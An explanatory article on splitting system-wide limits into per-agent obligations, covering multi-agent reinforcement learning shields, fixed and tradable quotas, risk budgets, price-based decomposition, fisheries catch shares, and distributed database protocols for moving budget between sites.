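# Splitting system-wide constraints into obligations for individual agents: quotas, distributed constraint satisfaction and assume-guarantee contracts

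## What does it mean to split a system-wide limit into obligations for each agent?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as robots, programs or the departments of a firm, that act in one environment while each controls only its own actions. The people who run such a system often need to limit what the group does as a whole, for example by keeping total spending under a cap or by preventing two trains from being on the same stretch of single track at the same time. Whether one train may enter the stretch depends on what the other does, and neither driver controls both.

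One way to enforce the limit is to have a central controller check every combination of actions before anyone acts. The controller has to exchange messages with every agent at every step, and Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many environments do not allow communication that fast. The computation needed to build the controller also grows exponentially with the number of agents, according to ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj, Amato and colleagues (2021) in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The alternative is to give each agent its own obligation in advance, so that the limit holds whenever every agent meets its obligation.

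Some notation makes this exact. Number the agents 1 to n and let Xᵢ be the set of behaviours open to agent i. A behaviour can be a single action, an amount of money or a whole plan for reacting to events. A joint behaviour (x₁, …, xₙ) picks one behaviour for each agent, so the set of all joint behaviours is X₁ × … × Xₙ. The global constraint is a subset S of that set, containing the joint behaviours that the limit allows. A local obligation for agent i is a subset Lᵢ of Xᵢ, the list from which agent i may choose. The obligations form a sound split if

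L₁ × … × Lₙ ⊆ S.

In words, every combination of individually permitted choices must satisfy the global constraint, including combinations that nobody intended. Each agent's list must also contain at least one behaviour. If a list were empty, that agent would have nothing it may do, and the product of the lists would be empty and so satisfy the condition trivially for any S.

### When the obligations can match the limit exactly

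A product set is a set of joint behaviours formed by letting each agent choose freely from its own list. Obligations that do not refer to other agents always permit a product set, L₁ × … × Lₙ, so they can reproduce S exactly only if S is itself a product set. In that case, the lists that form S can serve as the obligations. Otherwise, every sound split forbids some joint behaviour that the global constraint permits.

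Mixing permitted joint behaviours tests whether S can be split without loss. A mixture of two behaviours, x and y, copies some agents' choices from x and the rest from y. If S is a product set, every mixture of permitted behaviours is permitted. Conversely, suppose every such mixture is permitted, and for each agent i let pᵢ be a choice that occurs in at least one permitted joint behaviour. We can start from a permitted joint behaviour containing p₁, mix in p₂ from another, then p₃, and so on. Every step stays in S, so (p₁, …, pₙ) is permitted and S is a product set.

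When the test fails, some permitted behaviours x and y have a forbidden mixture. No sound split can allow both x and y, because it would then also allow the mixture. Suppose three departments share a budget of 30,000 euros. The first may spend 25,000 if the others spend nothing, and so may the second. If the first department follows the first plan and the second follows the second, together they spend 50,000. Fixed quotas, which give each department a numerical share of the total, must therefore rule out at least one of these plans.

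Splitting a system-wide limit can rule out almost all the joint behaviours it permits. Melcer and his co-authors mention a rule under which an even number of agents must pick a given action. With n agents who each either pick it or do not, the rule permits 2ⁿ⁻¹ joint behaviours. But if any agent keeps both options, it can turn an even count into an odd one by switching. Every sound split therefore leaves each agent exactly one option. With ten agents, this keeps only one of the 512 permitted joint behaviours.

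### Two agents and one forbidden pair

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the smallest interesting case. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the global constraint forbids only (1,1), so S contains (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). S fails the mixing test because combining agent 1's choice from (1,0) with agent 2's choice from (0,1) gives (1,1).

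Each agent can receive one of three non-empty lists, {0}, {1} or {0,1}, which gives nine candidate splits. Four of them put 1 on both lists and are unsound. These are the other five:

| Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Joint behaviours kept | Permitted behaviours given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0,1} | {0} | (0,0), (1,0) | (0,1) |
| {0} | {0,1} | (0,0), (0,1) | (1,0) |
| {0} | {0} | (0,0) | (1,0), (0,1) |
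| {1} | {0} | (1,0) | (0,0), (0,1) |
| {0} | {1} | (0,1) | (0,0), (1,0) |

The permissiveness of a split is how much of the behaviour allowed by the global constraint its local obligations still allow. The two splits that give one agent {0,1} and the other {0} each keep two of the three permitted pairs, and no sound split keeps more. Both are maximally permissive, meaning that any further entry on either agent's list would allow (1,1). Neither split contains the other, so permissiveness doesn't determine which to use, and someone has to decide which agent gets both options.

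Two plausible shortcuts for writing the lists go wrong here. The cautious one lets an agent take an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does, which yields {0} for both. This is sound, but it rules out both (1,0) and (0,1) when ruling out one would be enough. Adalat and his co-authors suppose that the team earns most from (1,0), in which case the cautious rule discards the best safe outcome. Their remedy is for agent 2 to promise always to choose 0, which lets agent 1 choose 1 again. This is a very simple assume-guarantee contract, in which what one agent may do depends on what another guarantees. The result, {0,1} × {0}, is still a product set, but a better one than the cautious rule gives.

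Caution can also leave agents with no permitted actions. Under the even-number rule, no action is safe against every choice by the others, so the cautious lists are empty even though sound splits exist. This also happens outside toy examples. In three of the six simulated tasks that Adalat and colleagues tried, filters built on the cautious principle could not enforce the chosen global constraint.

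The generous shortcut lets an agent take any action that is safe for some choice of the other. Each agent may choose 1 because the other might choose 0. Both lists are therefore {0,1}, and their product contains (1,1), so both agents can follow their lists and still violate the limit. In general, the product of the generous lists is the smallest product set that contains all of S, so the lists are sound only when S is itself a product set.

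How much a split gives up depends on what is measured. Adalat and colleagues compute the share of its available actions that each agent retains, but they warn against treating this share as the goal. Agents can retain many poor actions and still lose the most valuable combination. For example, the split {1} × {0} keeps one joint behaviour and {0} × {0,1} keeps two, but the first split is better for a team that gets its highest reward from (1,0).

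Melcer, Amato and Tripakis measured how many permitted joint actions are lost when a shield is split among agents. A shield is a filter that blocks an agent's actions when they could lead to a violation. In their first simulation, two agents, each choosing among five moves, had to avoid colliding on a grid. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per shield state, and the split version allowed 22.07, about 95 per cent as many. In a second simulation, where the agents had momentum, the figures were 21.67 and 20.81.

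These losses are small because two agents far apart on a grid cannot collide in one step, so the set of safe joint actions is already a product set. The split restricts the agents when they come close, by letting at most one of them move into a contested area. An average over shield states is therefore a poor guide to the loss in a task that keeps sending agents through the same corridor. Across the four maps in the first simulation, Melcer and colleagues (2022) found no consistent difference in reward between agents under the central and the split shields, although on one map with random starting positions the reward was lower under the split shields (80.3 against 88.4).

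### Limits on behaviour over time

Most limits apply to a whole run of a system rather than to a single choice that all agents make at once. A trace is the sequence of observable states or events in one run. For a single-lane bridge with cars arriving at both ends, a trace is the minute-by-minute record of which cars are waiting and which are on the bridge. A requirement on runs is the set of traces that meet it.

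Computer scientists divide such requirements into safety and liveness properties, a distinction Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition of liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that no two cars ever meet head-on on the bridge. Formally, every trace that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every waiting car gets across. Formally, every finite beginning has at least one continuation that meets the requirement. However long a driver has waited, they may still get across, so no observer can identify a moment at which the property failed. Requiring every car to get across within ten minutes is a safety property, because a car that has not crossed after ten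 minutes has already violated it.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their theorem divides a requirement by kind but does not specify which agent must do what. Both parts still matter to anyone writing local obligations. If drivers on the north side must never enter the bridge and drivers on the south side may enter at will, no head-on collision can occur, but the drivers on the north side never get across.

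A local view is the part of the system's state and history that one agent can observe. A driver behind a bend sees her own end of the bridge but not the queue at the other, so she cannot follow the rule "Enter only if nobody is waiting opposite", even if it would be a good one. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) builds this restriction into the definition of a local obligation, which assigns a list of permitted actions to each observation the agent can make. Two situations that look the same to an agent must therefore have the same list.

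Their example has two agents with two actions each. In one state the agents must choose the same action, and in the other they must choose opposite actions. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. One split has agent 1 always take the first action and agent 2 match or oppose it as the state requires. This split would meet the requirement in each state, but agent 2 cannot carry it out because it does not know which state it is in. If agent 2 instead always takes the first action and agent 1 adapts, the split works.

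### Four questions about any split

It is easy to run together four questions here, and a good answer to one does not bring a good answer to the next.

If every agent sees the whole state, a sound split exists whenever a safe joint behaviour does, because a designer can choose one such behaviour in advance and assign each agent its part. If agents have only limited local views, a sound split may not exist. If neither agent in the example could tell the two states apart, no fixed pair of actions would be right in both, so there would be no sound split, even though a central controller that saw the state could choose the right pair each time.

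Sound splits differ in how much they let the agents do. If every robot in a fleet is forbidden to move, the robots will never collide, so the split is sound but useless. Proving that a sound split exists is therefore not enough to show that a useful one does.

An agent may be unable to carry out its part of a system-wide limit because it doesn't know enough about the state or can't control the outcome. In one task studied by Adalat and colleagues, agents lay routes across a grid, and the global constraint requires each agent's reserved route to stay clear. The obligation to keep off a route has to fall on the owner's teammates, because the owner has no action that forces a teammate off it. Adalat and colleagues therefore accept a set of obligations only if the obligations together imply the global constraint and, from the start, the agents always have permitted actions that keep all the obligations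 intact. For agents to act without communicating, each must also be able to work out its permitted actions from what it has observed.

When agents observe different things, the general problem of finding a split is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case correctly. Melcer and colleagues (2024) propose a method that always terminates but sometimes reports failure where a split may exist. Adalat and colleagues instead search through candidate sets of obligations. For a simulated platoon of cars, they examined 12,001 candidates and certified 22. Their search ran in a fixed order up to a cap, so the ratio is weak evidence of how rare usable splits are, though it does show that most of the candidates one might write down fail.

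Splitting a limit also doesn't always avoid the computation that central control requires. The 2022 and 2024 methods of Melcer, Amato and Tripakis both compute a central shield before the system runs, then divide it up so that the agents no longer need to communicate during operation.

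## When can a numerical cap be divided into fixed quotas, and what is lost?

A cap on a total is the easiest system-wide limit to split, because checking that a split is sound takes only addition. Suppose agent i uses an amount xᵢ of something, such as money, fuel or fish, and the global constraint is x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ B. Give each agent i a quota bᵢ, and choose the quotas so that together they come to no more than B. If every agent keeps xᵢ ≤ bᵢ, then

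x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

No agent has to know what the others are using.

Any other kind of separate obligation can be replaced by fixed quotas that permit at least as much. Suppose each agent has a list of permitted amounts, and every combination of choices from the lists keeps the total within the cap B. Let bᵢ be the largest amount on agent i's list. The agents may all choose their largest amounts at once, so these amounts add up to at most B and are valid quotas. They also permit everything the lists permitted. Finding the most permissive split of a cap among n agents therefore only requires choosing n numbers.

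Fixed quotas can still rule out most of the allowed combinations. If n agents share a cap B and can use any non-negative amounts, equal quotas of B/n keep a fraction n!/nⁿ of the volume of allowed combinations, and no other quotas keep more. This fraction is half for two agents, 22 per cent for three and 0.04 per cent for ten. But nobody would want most of the lost combinations, such as one agent using everything, so a better measure of the loss must be based on what the agents are likely to need.

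### What the addition takes for granted

The inequality holds even if some agents' use is negative, as when a department earns money and pays it into the shared budget. But timing then matters, because a department with a quota of 10,000 euros could spend 15,000 in March and recover 5,000 in December. It would meet its quota for the year, although the shared account may have run out of money in spring. If use is never negative, each agent's running total can only rise, so an agent within its quota at the end was within it all along. An agent that breaks down and uses nothing also does no harm, provided that no quota required an agent to pay in.

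Each agent must report the quantity that the cap limits, or an amount at least as large. If departments count the invoices they have paid but not the orders they have placed, they can all be within quota while the firm owes more than it has.

A per-agent limit also caps the total only if someone controls the number of agents. If each of n agents may use up to c, the total can reach n × c, which grows with every agent added. A rule that each account may send 100 messages a day doesn't limit a person who can open more accounts, or a program that can start copies of itself. Dividing a fixed total B into shares avoids this problem. If agent i holds a fraction sᵢ of B and the fractions add up to at most 1, a newcomer can get a share only if someone else gives one up.

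Fisheries regulators have tried both vessel catch limits and catch shares. Nowlis and van Benthem (2012), in *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?*, describe monthly or bimonthly limits on each vessel's catch, which regulators combine with a fixed number of licences and a cap for the whole fleet. They contrast these limits with catch shares, which are fixed percentages of the total allowable catch, the amount of a fish stock that everyone together may take in a season.

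Percentage quotas protect the cap only if someone makes sure that they add up to no more than 100. Russia set its own quota for North-East Atlantic mackerel in 2026 at 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5 per cent of the total allowable catch, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). That was nearly five times its 2004 quota. When one party increases its share, the quotas still fit under the cap only if the others reduce theirs. The region's fisheries commission instead capped Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, and the EU, the UK and Iceland can turn away vessels that carry more.

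### What separate quotas cost when demand varies

Suppose ten agents need some resource, and their demands are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 3. All the figures here are calculated from this invented example.

If the agents draw on one shared pot, only their total demand matters. Its mean is 100, and its standard deviation is 3 × √10, or about 9.49, because variances of independent quantities add. A normal variable stays below its mean plus 2.326 standard deviations 99 per cent of the time, so a pot of 100 + 2.326 × 9.49 ≈ 122 units is enough that often.

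With separate quotas, each agent's quota has to cover that agent's unusually high needs. For all ten quotas to suffice 99 per cent of the time, each must suffice with probability 0.99^(1/10), or about 99.9 per cent. Each quota must therefore be 3.089 standard deviations above the mean, or 19.27 units, for a total of about 193 units.

| Arrangement | Total units | Probability that all ten agents get what they need |
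|---|---|---|
| One shared pot | 122 | 99% |
| The same 122 units cut into ten equal quotas | 122 | 7% |
| Ten quotas that are each sufficient 99% of the time | 170 | 90% |
| Ten quotas that are all sufficient 99% of the time | 193 | 99% |

The quotas therefore need 58 per cent more than the pot. In the pot, one agent's low demand tends to offset another's high demand, but under quotas no agent can use what another leaves unused. The gap widens as the group grows, because the safety margin in the pot rises only with the square root of the number of agents. For a hundred agents, the pot needs about 1,070 units and the quotas about 2,115.

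The saving from pooling depends on the demands varying independently. If all ten rise and fall together, nobody has spare units when somebody else is short, so the shared pool needs 170 units and ten quotas of 17 work equally well. For example, departments whose costs all follow the price of energy lose little when they give up a common budget.

Agents drawing on a shared pot must first find out how much is left. In the independent case, fixed quotas avoid this communication but require the extra 71 units.

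### Dividing up a risk of failure

A cap on a probability can also be divided into quotas. Suppose the operator of ten drones wants the chance that any of them crashes to be at most 1 per cent. By Boole's inequality (the union bound), the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this to replace one joint limit ξ with individual limits γ₁, γ₂, … that sum to at most ξ. Each γ is a risk budget, a quota of failure probability. The operator could give each drone a budget of 0.1 per cent.

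The inequality holds whether the drones crash independently, all together or never on the same flight. If the fleet flies many times, there are at least as many crashes as flights with a crash, because each of those flights has at least one. Each drone's budget does have to hold when the others are flying too, because a crash probability measured for a drone flying alone may be too low for a crowded sky.

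The union bound is wasteful when failures tend to happen together. If ten drones each have an independent 0.1 per cent risk of crashing, the chance of at least one crash is 0.996 per cent, so the bound of 1 per cent is almost exact. If a single gust brings down all ten or none, the chance is 0.1 per cent, and the operator could have allowed each drone ten times the risk. Similarly, if the planner in the example above doesn't know that the ten demands move together and uses the union bound, she will allocate 193 units when 170 would be enough.

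Much of the work on risk budgets concerns a single vehicle and divides the risk among the constraints and moments of one plan. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) considers a passenger who wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts within 30 minutes, with at most a 0.001 per cent risk of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Earlier planners had given every constraint the same budget. Ono et al. found this needlessly cautious because a moment in open sky gets as much risk as a moment beside the storm, where a little more would allow a shorter route. Their planner chooses the budgets and the route together.

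Other methods improve on equal budgets with less computation. To avoid a box-shaped obstacle, a vehicle needs to be clear of only one of the obstacle's faces at any moment, but equal division gives every face a budget. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) sets the budget for the irrelevant faces to zero. With five four-sided obstacles and 20 time steps, this would leave 100 constraints sharing the risk instead of 400, so each could have four times as much. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) starts from a provisional division, estimates the collision risk at each point of the path, and moves budget from points where the risk is well below the budget to points where it is above.

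*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) sets a penalty per unit of risk for several agents that share one risk limit. Each agent picks its best path after taking the penalty into account. The search starts with a penalty of zero. If the agents' combined risk is over the limit, it tries a penalty of 1 and keeps doubling it until the combined risk falls below the limit, then narrows down the penalty between the last two tried. If even the safest paths add up to too much risk, no penalty can bring the total within the limit.

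### Equal shares, proportional shares and a common price

The same approach works for any divisible resource. Let vᵢ(b) be the value agent i gets from a quota of b. The best division maximises v₁(b₁) + … + vₙ(bₙ) while keeping b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B. The cap makes each agent's best quota depend on the others' quotas, but a price λ per unit, known as a Lagrange multiplier, lets each agent choose separately by maximising vᵢ(b) − λb. A coordinator looks for the λ at which the chosen amounts add up to B. This method is called dual decomposition.

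Two agents share a cap of 10 units. Agent 1 values b units at 12b − b²/2, so an extra unit is worth 12 − b to it. Agent 2 values b units at 8b − b²/2, so an extra unit is worth 8 − b. If the resource were free, they would take 12 and 8 units, twice what is available. At a price of λ per unit, each agent buys until an extra unit is worth λ, so agent 1 buys 12 − λ units and agent 2 buys 8 − λ. These add up to 10 when λ = 5.

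| Rule | Agent 1's quota | Agent 2's quota | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| Shares in proportion to the amounts wanted for free | 6 | 4 | 78 |
| Common price of 5 | 7 | 3 | 79 |

At the common price, the last unit is worth 5 to both agents, so moving a unit from one to the other cannot raise the total. Equal shares need no information about the agents and here lose 4 of the 79. Proportional shares lose only 1, but they give agents a reason to exaggerate. If agent 2 claims to want 12 units, it gets 5 instead of 4, which raises its own value from 24 to 27.5 and lowers the total from 78 to 75. Prices don't remove this problem. Martin Weitzman pointed out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that self-interested producers have a reason to distort what they tell the planner during planning, whether the planner uses prices or quotas. He also noted that a suitable price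 may not exist unless costs and benefits have the right curvature. In the two-agent case, it exists because each further unit is worth less than the one before.

The price of 5 keeps total use within the cap, but the coordinator has to find it first. Suppose she starts at zero and raises the price each round by a quarter of the excess demand. The price goes from 0 to 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375, and the agents' total use falls from 20 to 15, 12.5 and 11.25. The excess halves each round but never reaches zero, so if the agents act on each price as she announces it, they exceed the cap in every round. Larger steps can be worse. If she changes the price by the whole excess, total use alternates between 16 and 4 from the third round on.

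This isn't limited to the example. *Achieving violation-free distributed optimization under coupling constraints* (2024) reviews methods of this family and notes that the agents' choices meet the shared limit only asymptotically, meaning that the violation shrinks towards zero over successive rounds. *On the Primal Feasibility in Dual Decomposition Methods* (2021) makes a similar point about an earlier convergence result, under which the choices can still violate the limit after any number of rounds.

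One remedy is to negotiate before anyone acts. *Decentralized Control via Dynamic Stochastic Prices* (2016) describes such a scheme for electricity grids. The grid operator announces tentative prices and the agents respond with tentative bids, repeating this until both settle. The current price takes effect only after that.

Another method is to adjust the quotas themselves while keeping their sum fixed. Engineers call this primal decomposition or right-hand-side allocation, and *Distributed Constraint-Coupled Optimization via Primal Decomposition over Random Time-Varying Graphs* (2020) describes it as treating the constraint as a limited resource to share out. Suppose two agents start with quotas of 5 each, and an extra unit is worth 7 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2. Some quota should then move to agent 1. If each step moves a quarter of the current difference in value, the quotas become 6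 and 4, then 6.5 and 3.5, then 6.75 and 3.25. They add up to 10 at every step, so stopping early loses a little value but cannot cause the agents to exceed the cap. With more complicated constraints, each step must also leave every agent with at least one feasible option. The update rule in *A New Family of Feasible Methods for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2021) ensures this. Moving quota that agents are already using is harder, since a lost or repeated message could let two of them use the same unit.

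### When circumstances change after the decision

A price that has settled can still miss its target if costs then turn out differently. Weitzman's paper compares a planner who fixes the quantity of some good, such as clean air, with one who fixes a price and lets the producer decide. Neither planner knows exactly what production will cost. He approximates benefits and costs by quadratic curves near the best quantity and derives the expected advantage of the price:

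Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output, and B″, which is negative, is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes. (B stands for benefits here, not the cap.) Under a fixed price, a producer cuts output by a/C″ when its marginal cost exceeds the planner's estimate by a. The term σ²/(2C″) is the gain from producing less when production is expensive. The term with B″ is the loss from varying output, because when benefits are curved, a shortfall reduces them by more than an equal surplus raises them.

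Δ has the same sign as C″ + B″, so a fixed quantity is better exactly when benefits are more sharply curved than costs. With σ² = 4 and C″ = 1, the price has an advantage of 1 when B″ = −0.5, and the quantity has an advantage of 4 when B″ = −3. Uncertainty about benefits does not affect Δ if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

A hard cap is an extreme case of a steep curve, because going slightly over does great harm. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply aircraft is inefficient because some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price might bring too few planes, which would be a disaster.

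Prices look better with many producers. If their costs vary independently, their errors partly cancel in the total, as the ten agents' demands did, and the loss term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of producers. A price also shifts production to whichever producers turn out to be cheapest. Tradable quotas aim to combine this shift with a fixed total. The authorities set the total, and holders buy and sell shares of it at a price they agree among themselves.

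### Did dividing the catch save fish stocks?

Fisheries are the largest field test of tradable quotas. Authorities set a total allowable catch, and fishers hold percentages of it that they can sell. The quotas can't add up to more than the total, but fishers may exceed their quotas, and the authorities may set the total too high. Economists have argued that dividing the catch helps with both problems. A fisher with a secure share doesn't have to race others for it, and has a reason to support a cautious total because the share is worth more when fish are plentiful.

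Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested this on records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, 121 of which had tradable quotas by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest catch up to then. By 2003, about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this definition, and fisheries with tradable quotas had about half the collapse rate of those without.

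In a first regression, the estimated reduction in the probability of collapse was 13.7 percentage points. Fisheries with quotas might already have been healthier, so the study also compared them with fisheries in similar ecosystems or with similar species. The difference shrank to about 7 points. Each further year under quotas lowered the probability by roughly another half point, about enough to cancel the worldwide upward trend. In a simulation in which every fishery adopted quotas in 1970, only 9 per cent had collapsed by 2003.

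Nowlis and van Benthem object that the comparison group included fisheries open to anyone, with no cap, so the result mixes the effect of dividing a cap with the effect of having one. They also doubt the catch records. Another analysis of the same data had found that catches tripled in the two decades after tradable quotas came in, following an initial cut of only about 20 per cent. Nowlis and van Benthem could not reproduce such a recovery in standard models of fish populations unless the stocks had been badly depleted, which they thought unlikely. Better reporting, which often comes with quotas, could explain the increase. It could also affect the 2008 result, because that study defines a collapse as a fall in recorded catch.

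Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, examined cause and effect more closely, using data on some 800 species in 170 national fishing zones. They found that fisheries with and without quotas were already developing differently before the quotas began, which undermines a simple comparison. To address this, they added controls that change over time. They also predicted fishing quotas from a country's use of quotas for forests, water, hunting and pollution, which shouldn't depend on the state of any one fish stock. Countries that adopt such schemes may also govern their fisheries better in other ways, so this method doesn't settle whether the quotas themselves made the difference. With these adjustments, they still found that quotas lowered the probability of collapse by about 7 to 8 per cent on average, though the effect took a decade to appear. Transferable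 quotas did better than non-transferable ones.

The evidence is weaker when researchers measure the fish in the sea instead of the catch. In the small sample for which Isaksen and Richter had such data, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant. They also review studies in which quotas made catches steadier without a clear effect on the average amount of fish. A cap can also work without being divided. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* (2013) reports that groundfish stocks in western North America with only a fleet-wide cap also mostly stayed within their management targets, and attributes this to adequate enforcement and to caps that followed scientific advice. The evidence that quotas reduce collapses is fairly good, but much of the benefit may come from the cap and the monitoring that accompany them.

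### Fish that die outside the quota

Fishing quotas fail the requirement of a correct measure most obviously in monitoring. If the authorities count only the fish that a boat lands, they miss those the crew throws back dead. Suppose a boat has quotas for 100 tonnes of haddock and 10 tonnes of cod, and its nets bring up one tonne of cod with every five of haddock. By the time it has filled its haddock quota, it has caught 20 tonnes of cod. It can land 10, throw 10 overboard and still be recorded as within both quotas. If every boat does this, the fleet kills twice as much cod as the cap allows.

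New Zealand manages its commercial fisheries mainly through quotas, and an official impact statement, Fisheries New Zealand's *Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2022), acknowledged that the system in some ways discouraged good practice in reducing unwanted catch. The government then began putting cameras on boats. By February 2024, when 123 of about 255 vessels had them, the Ministry for Primary Industries (2024) noted that fishers were reporting substantially more discards. RNZ (2024), the public broadcaster, put the rise in volume at 46 per cent. Crews probably did not start throwing away more fish once they were on camera. The industry said they may have been reporting more carefully, which suggests that the earlier records were too low. England plans a similar change. Defra's *New cameras and sensors to help protect fish stocks & marine life* (2026) announced that large trawlers fishing for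 shoaling species such as mackerel and herring must carry cameras and sensors from November 2028.

Counting every fish makes the quotas sound again, but dividing the cap can then leave some quota unused. If the boat in the example has to land and count all its cod, it must stop fishing after 50 tonnes of haddock, with half its haddock quota left. The European Union requires boats to land their catch in this way. Baird Maritime's *Fisheries advisory councils call for comprehensive reform of EU landing obligation* reported that two EU fisheries advisory councils called for a thorough reform in December 2025 because boats in mixed fisheries cannot yet catch only the species they want. The councils' requests included keeping the pools through which boats exchange quota, so that fisheries do not have to close early.

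## How can quotas move between agents while the total stays capped?

A fishing boat that has run out of cod quota can keep fishing if another boat transfers some of its own. The fleet stays within its cap as long as no tonne counts towards both boats' quotas at once. Transfers reduce the waste from fixed quotas, because units that one agent doesn't need can go to another that does. But the agents have to send each other messages, and a message can arrive late, twice or not at all. Database researchers worked on this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, and it now arises again with AI agents that spend money and hand parts of their budgets to other agents.

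### From a shared balance to separate rights

A database normally protects a number, such as the stock of a product, by locking it while one transaction changes it, so other transactions have to wait. Patrick O'Neil's escrow method of 1986 avoids the wait by letting a transaction reserve the amount it may need. If a shop has 40 items and one order reserves 15, other orders can draw on the remaining 25 straight away. If the customer cancels, those 15 become available again. According to *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994), O'Neil designed the method for a single database and proposed its use for copies in several places as a research topic.

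The cap is harder to enforce when sites keep separate copies of the balance, because each site can see only its own copy. Suppose two sites both record that one unit remains, and the connection between them fails. Each site then spends the unit and records a balance of 0. When the connection returns, the copies agree on 0. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, use this case to show that copies can settle on a valid-looking balance even though the sites have spent two units when only one remained.

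The solution is to give each site its own spending rights instead of a copy of the balance. A site may spend only the rights it holds, and it can transfer unused ones to another site. Each site's rights are a quota that can change over time. We can still show that the total is within the cap by adding up the quotas, as long as their sum never exceeds the cap, even in the middle of a transfer.

### The giver lowers its limit first

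The demarcation protocol moves such rights between databases. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina designed it to avoid the usual method, two-phase commit, in which all the sites lock the data and confirm that they can make a change before making it. This takes two rounds of messages. If a site fails partway through, the others may have to keep the data locked because they can't tell whether the change took effect.

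Suppose two departments share a cap of 100 units, with limits of 60 and 40, and the first wants to give the second 10 units. The transfer has four steps:

1. The first department checks that it has used no more than 50 units.
2. It lowers its own limit from 60 to 50, so the limits now total 90.
3. It sends a message that allows the second department to add 10.
4. When the message arrives, the second department raises its limit from 40 to 50, and the limits total 100 again.

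If the second department raised its limit before the first lowered its own, the limits would total 110 until the first did so. During that time, the first could spend 60 and the second 50. Shortening the time between the two changes doesn't remove the danger, and a crash between them could make it last for days. If the first department lowers its limit first, the limits never total more than 100, even if the process stops partway.

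The second department can ask the first for units, and the first alone decides whether to give them. Both can keep spending within their current limits until it decides.

Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina mostly discuss a floor instead of a cap. Two air bases with 80 aircraft each must keep at least 100 between them. If each has a minimum of 50, it can send out 30 aircraft without consulting the other. With a floor, a base gives up some of its allowance by raising its own minimum, and the other may then lower its minimum by the same amount.

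In the same example, the two bases can work out how much to move. Suppose the first base has 61 aircraft and a minimum of 45, while the second has a minimum of 55 and its stock has fallen to 57. With only two to spare, the second base asks for help and reports its stock. The first base works out that the two together have 61 + 57 − 100 = 18 to spare. To leave each base with nine to spare, it raises its own minimum by 7 to 52 and tells the second base to lower its minimum by 7 to 48.

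If the message in step 3 never arrives, the departments' limits stay at a total of 90, which is safe but leaves 10 units unusable. The first department can't take the units back after a day's silence, because the message may still be on its way. A repeated message is more dangerous. Because the message is an instruction to add 10, a receiver that acted on it twice would raise its limit to 60, and the limits would total 110. The sites therefore need a way to recognise duplicates.

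If sites send each other changes to their limits instead of the new limits, a site can make several transfers in a row and the messages can arrive in any order. In an earlier protocol by Carvalho and Roucariol (1982), sites sent their new limits, and a site had to wait for every other site involved to acknowledge one change before it could pass on the next.

The method needs some slack to divide. If two plants must pay exactly the same hourly wage, neither can change its rate alone, and every change requires two-phase commit or something like it. If the rates may differ by up to 50 cents, each plant can adjust its own within a range. The protocol also protects only written constraints, whereas conventional locking protects unwritten ones too, as long as each transaction on its own respects them.

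### Keeping count when messages repeat

Databases for large websites often keep copies of the same data, called replicas, in several data centres. Customers update the nearest replica, and the replicas exchange their changes later. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) designed the Bounded Counter for such databases in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*. It stays within a limit even when messages repeat.

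In the paper's example, a counter starts at 40 and may not fall below 10, so there are 40 − 10 = 30 rights to subtract 1. Replica 0 holds all 30 at first and gives 10 to each of the other two replicas. The three replicas then subtract 5, 4 and 2. Replica 1 also adds 1, which creates a new right.

| | Rights created | Rights received | Rights given away | Rights used | Rights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
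| Replica 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Replica 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Replica 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The counter is now 40 + 1 − 11 = 30, and the replicas hold 20 rights between them. If they used all 20 at once, the counter would fall to exactly 10.

The replicas send running totals, so receiving the same message twice changes nothing. For example, replica 0 reports that it has given replica 1 a total of 10 so far, rather than telling it to add 10. If replica 0 later gives 5 more, it reports 15. These totals never fall, so a replica that receives two different figures for the same total keeps the larger one, even if the smaller one arrives later. A lost message does no lasting harm, because the next one contains the same totals.

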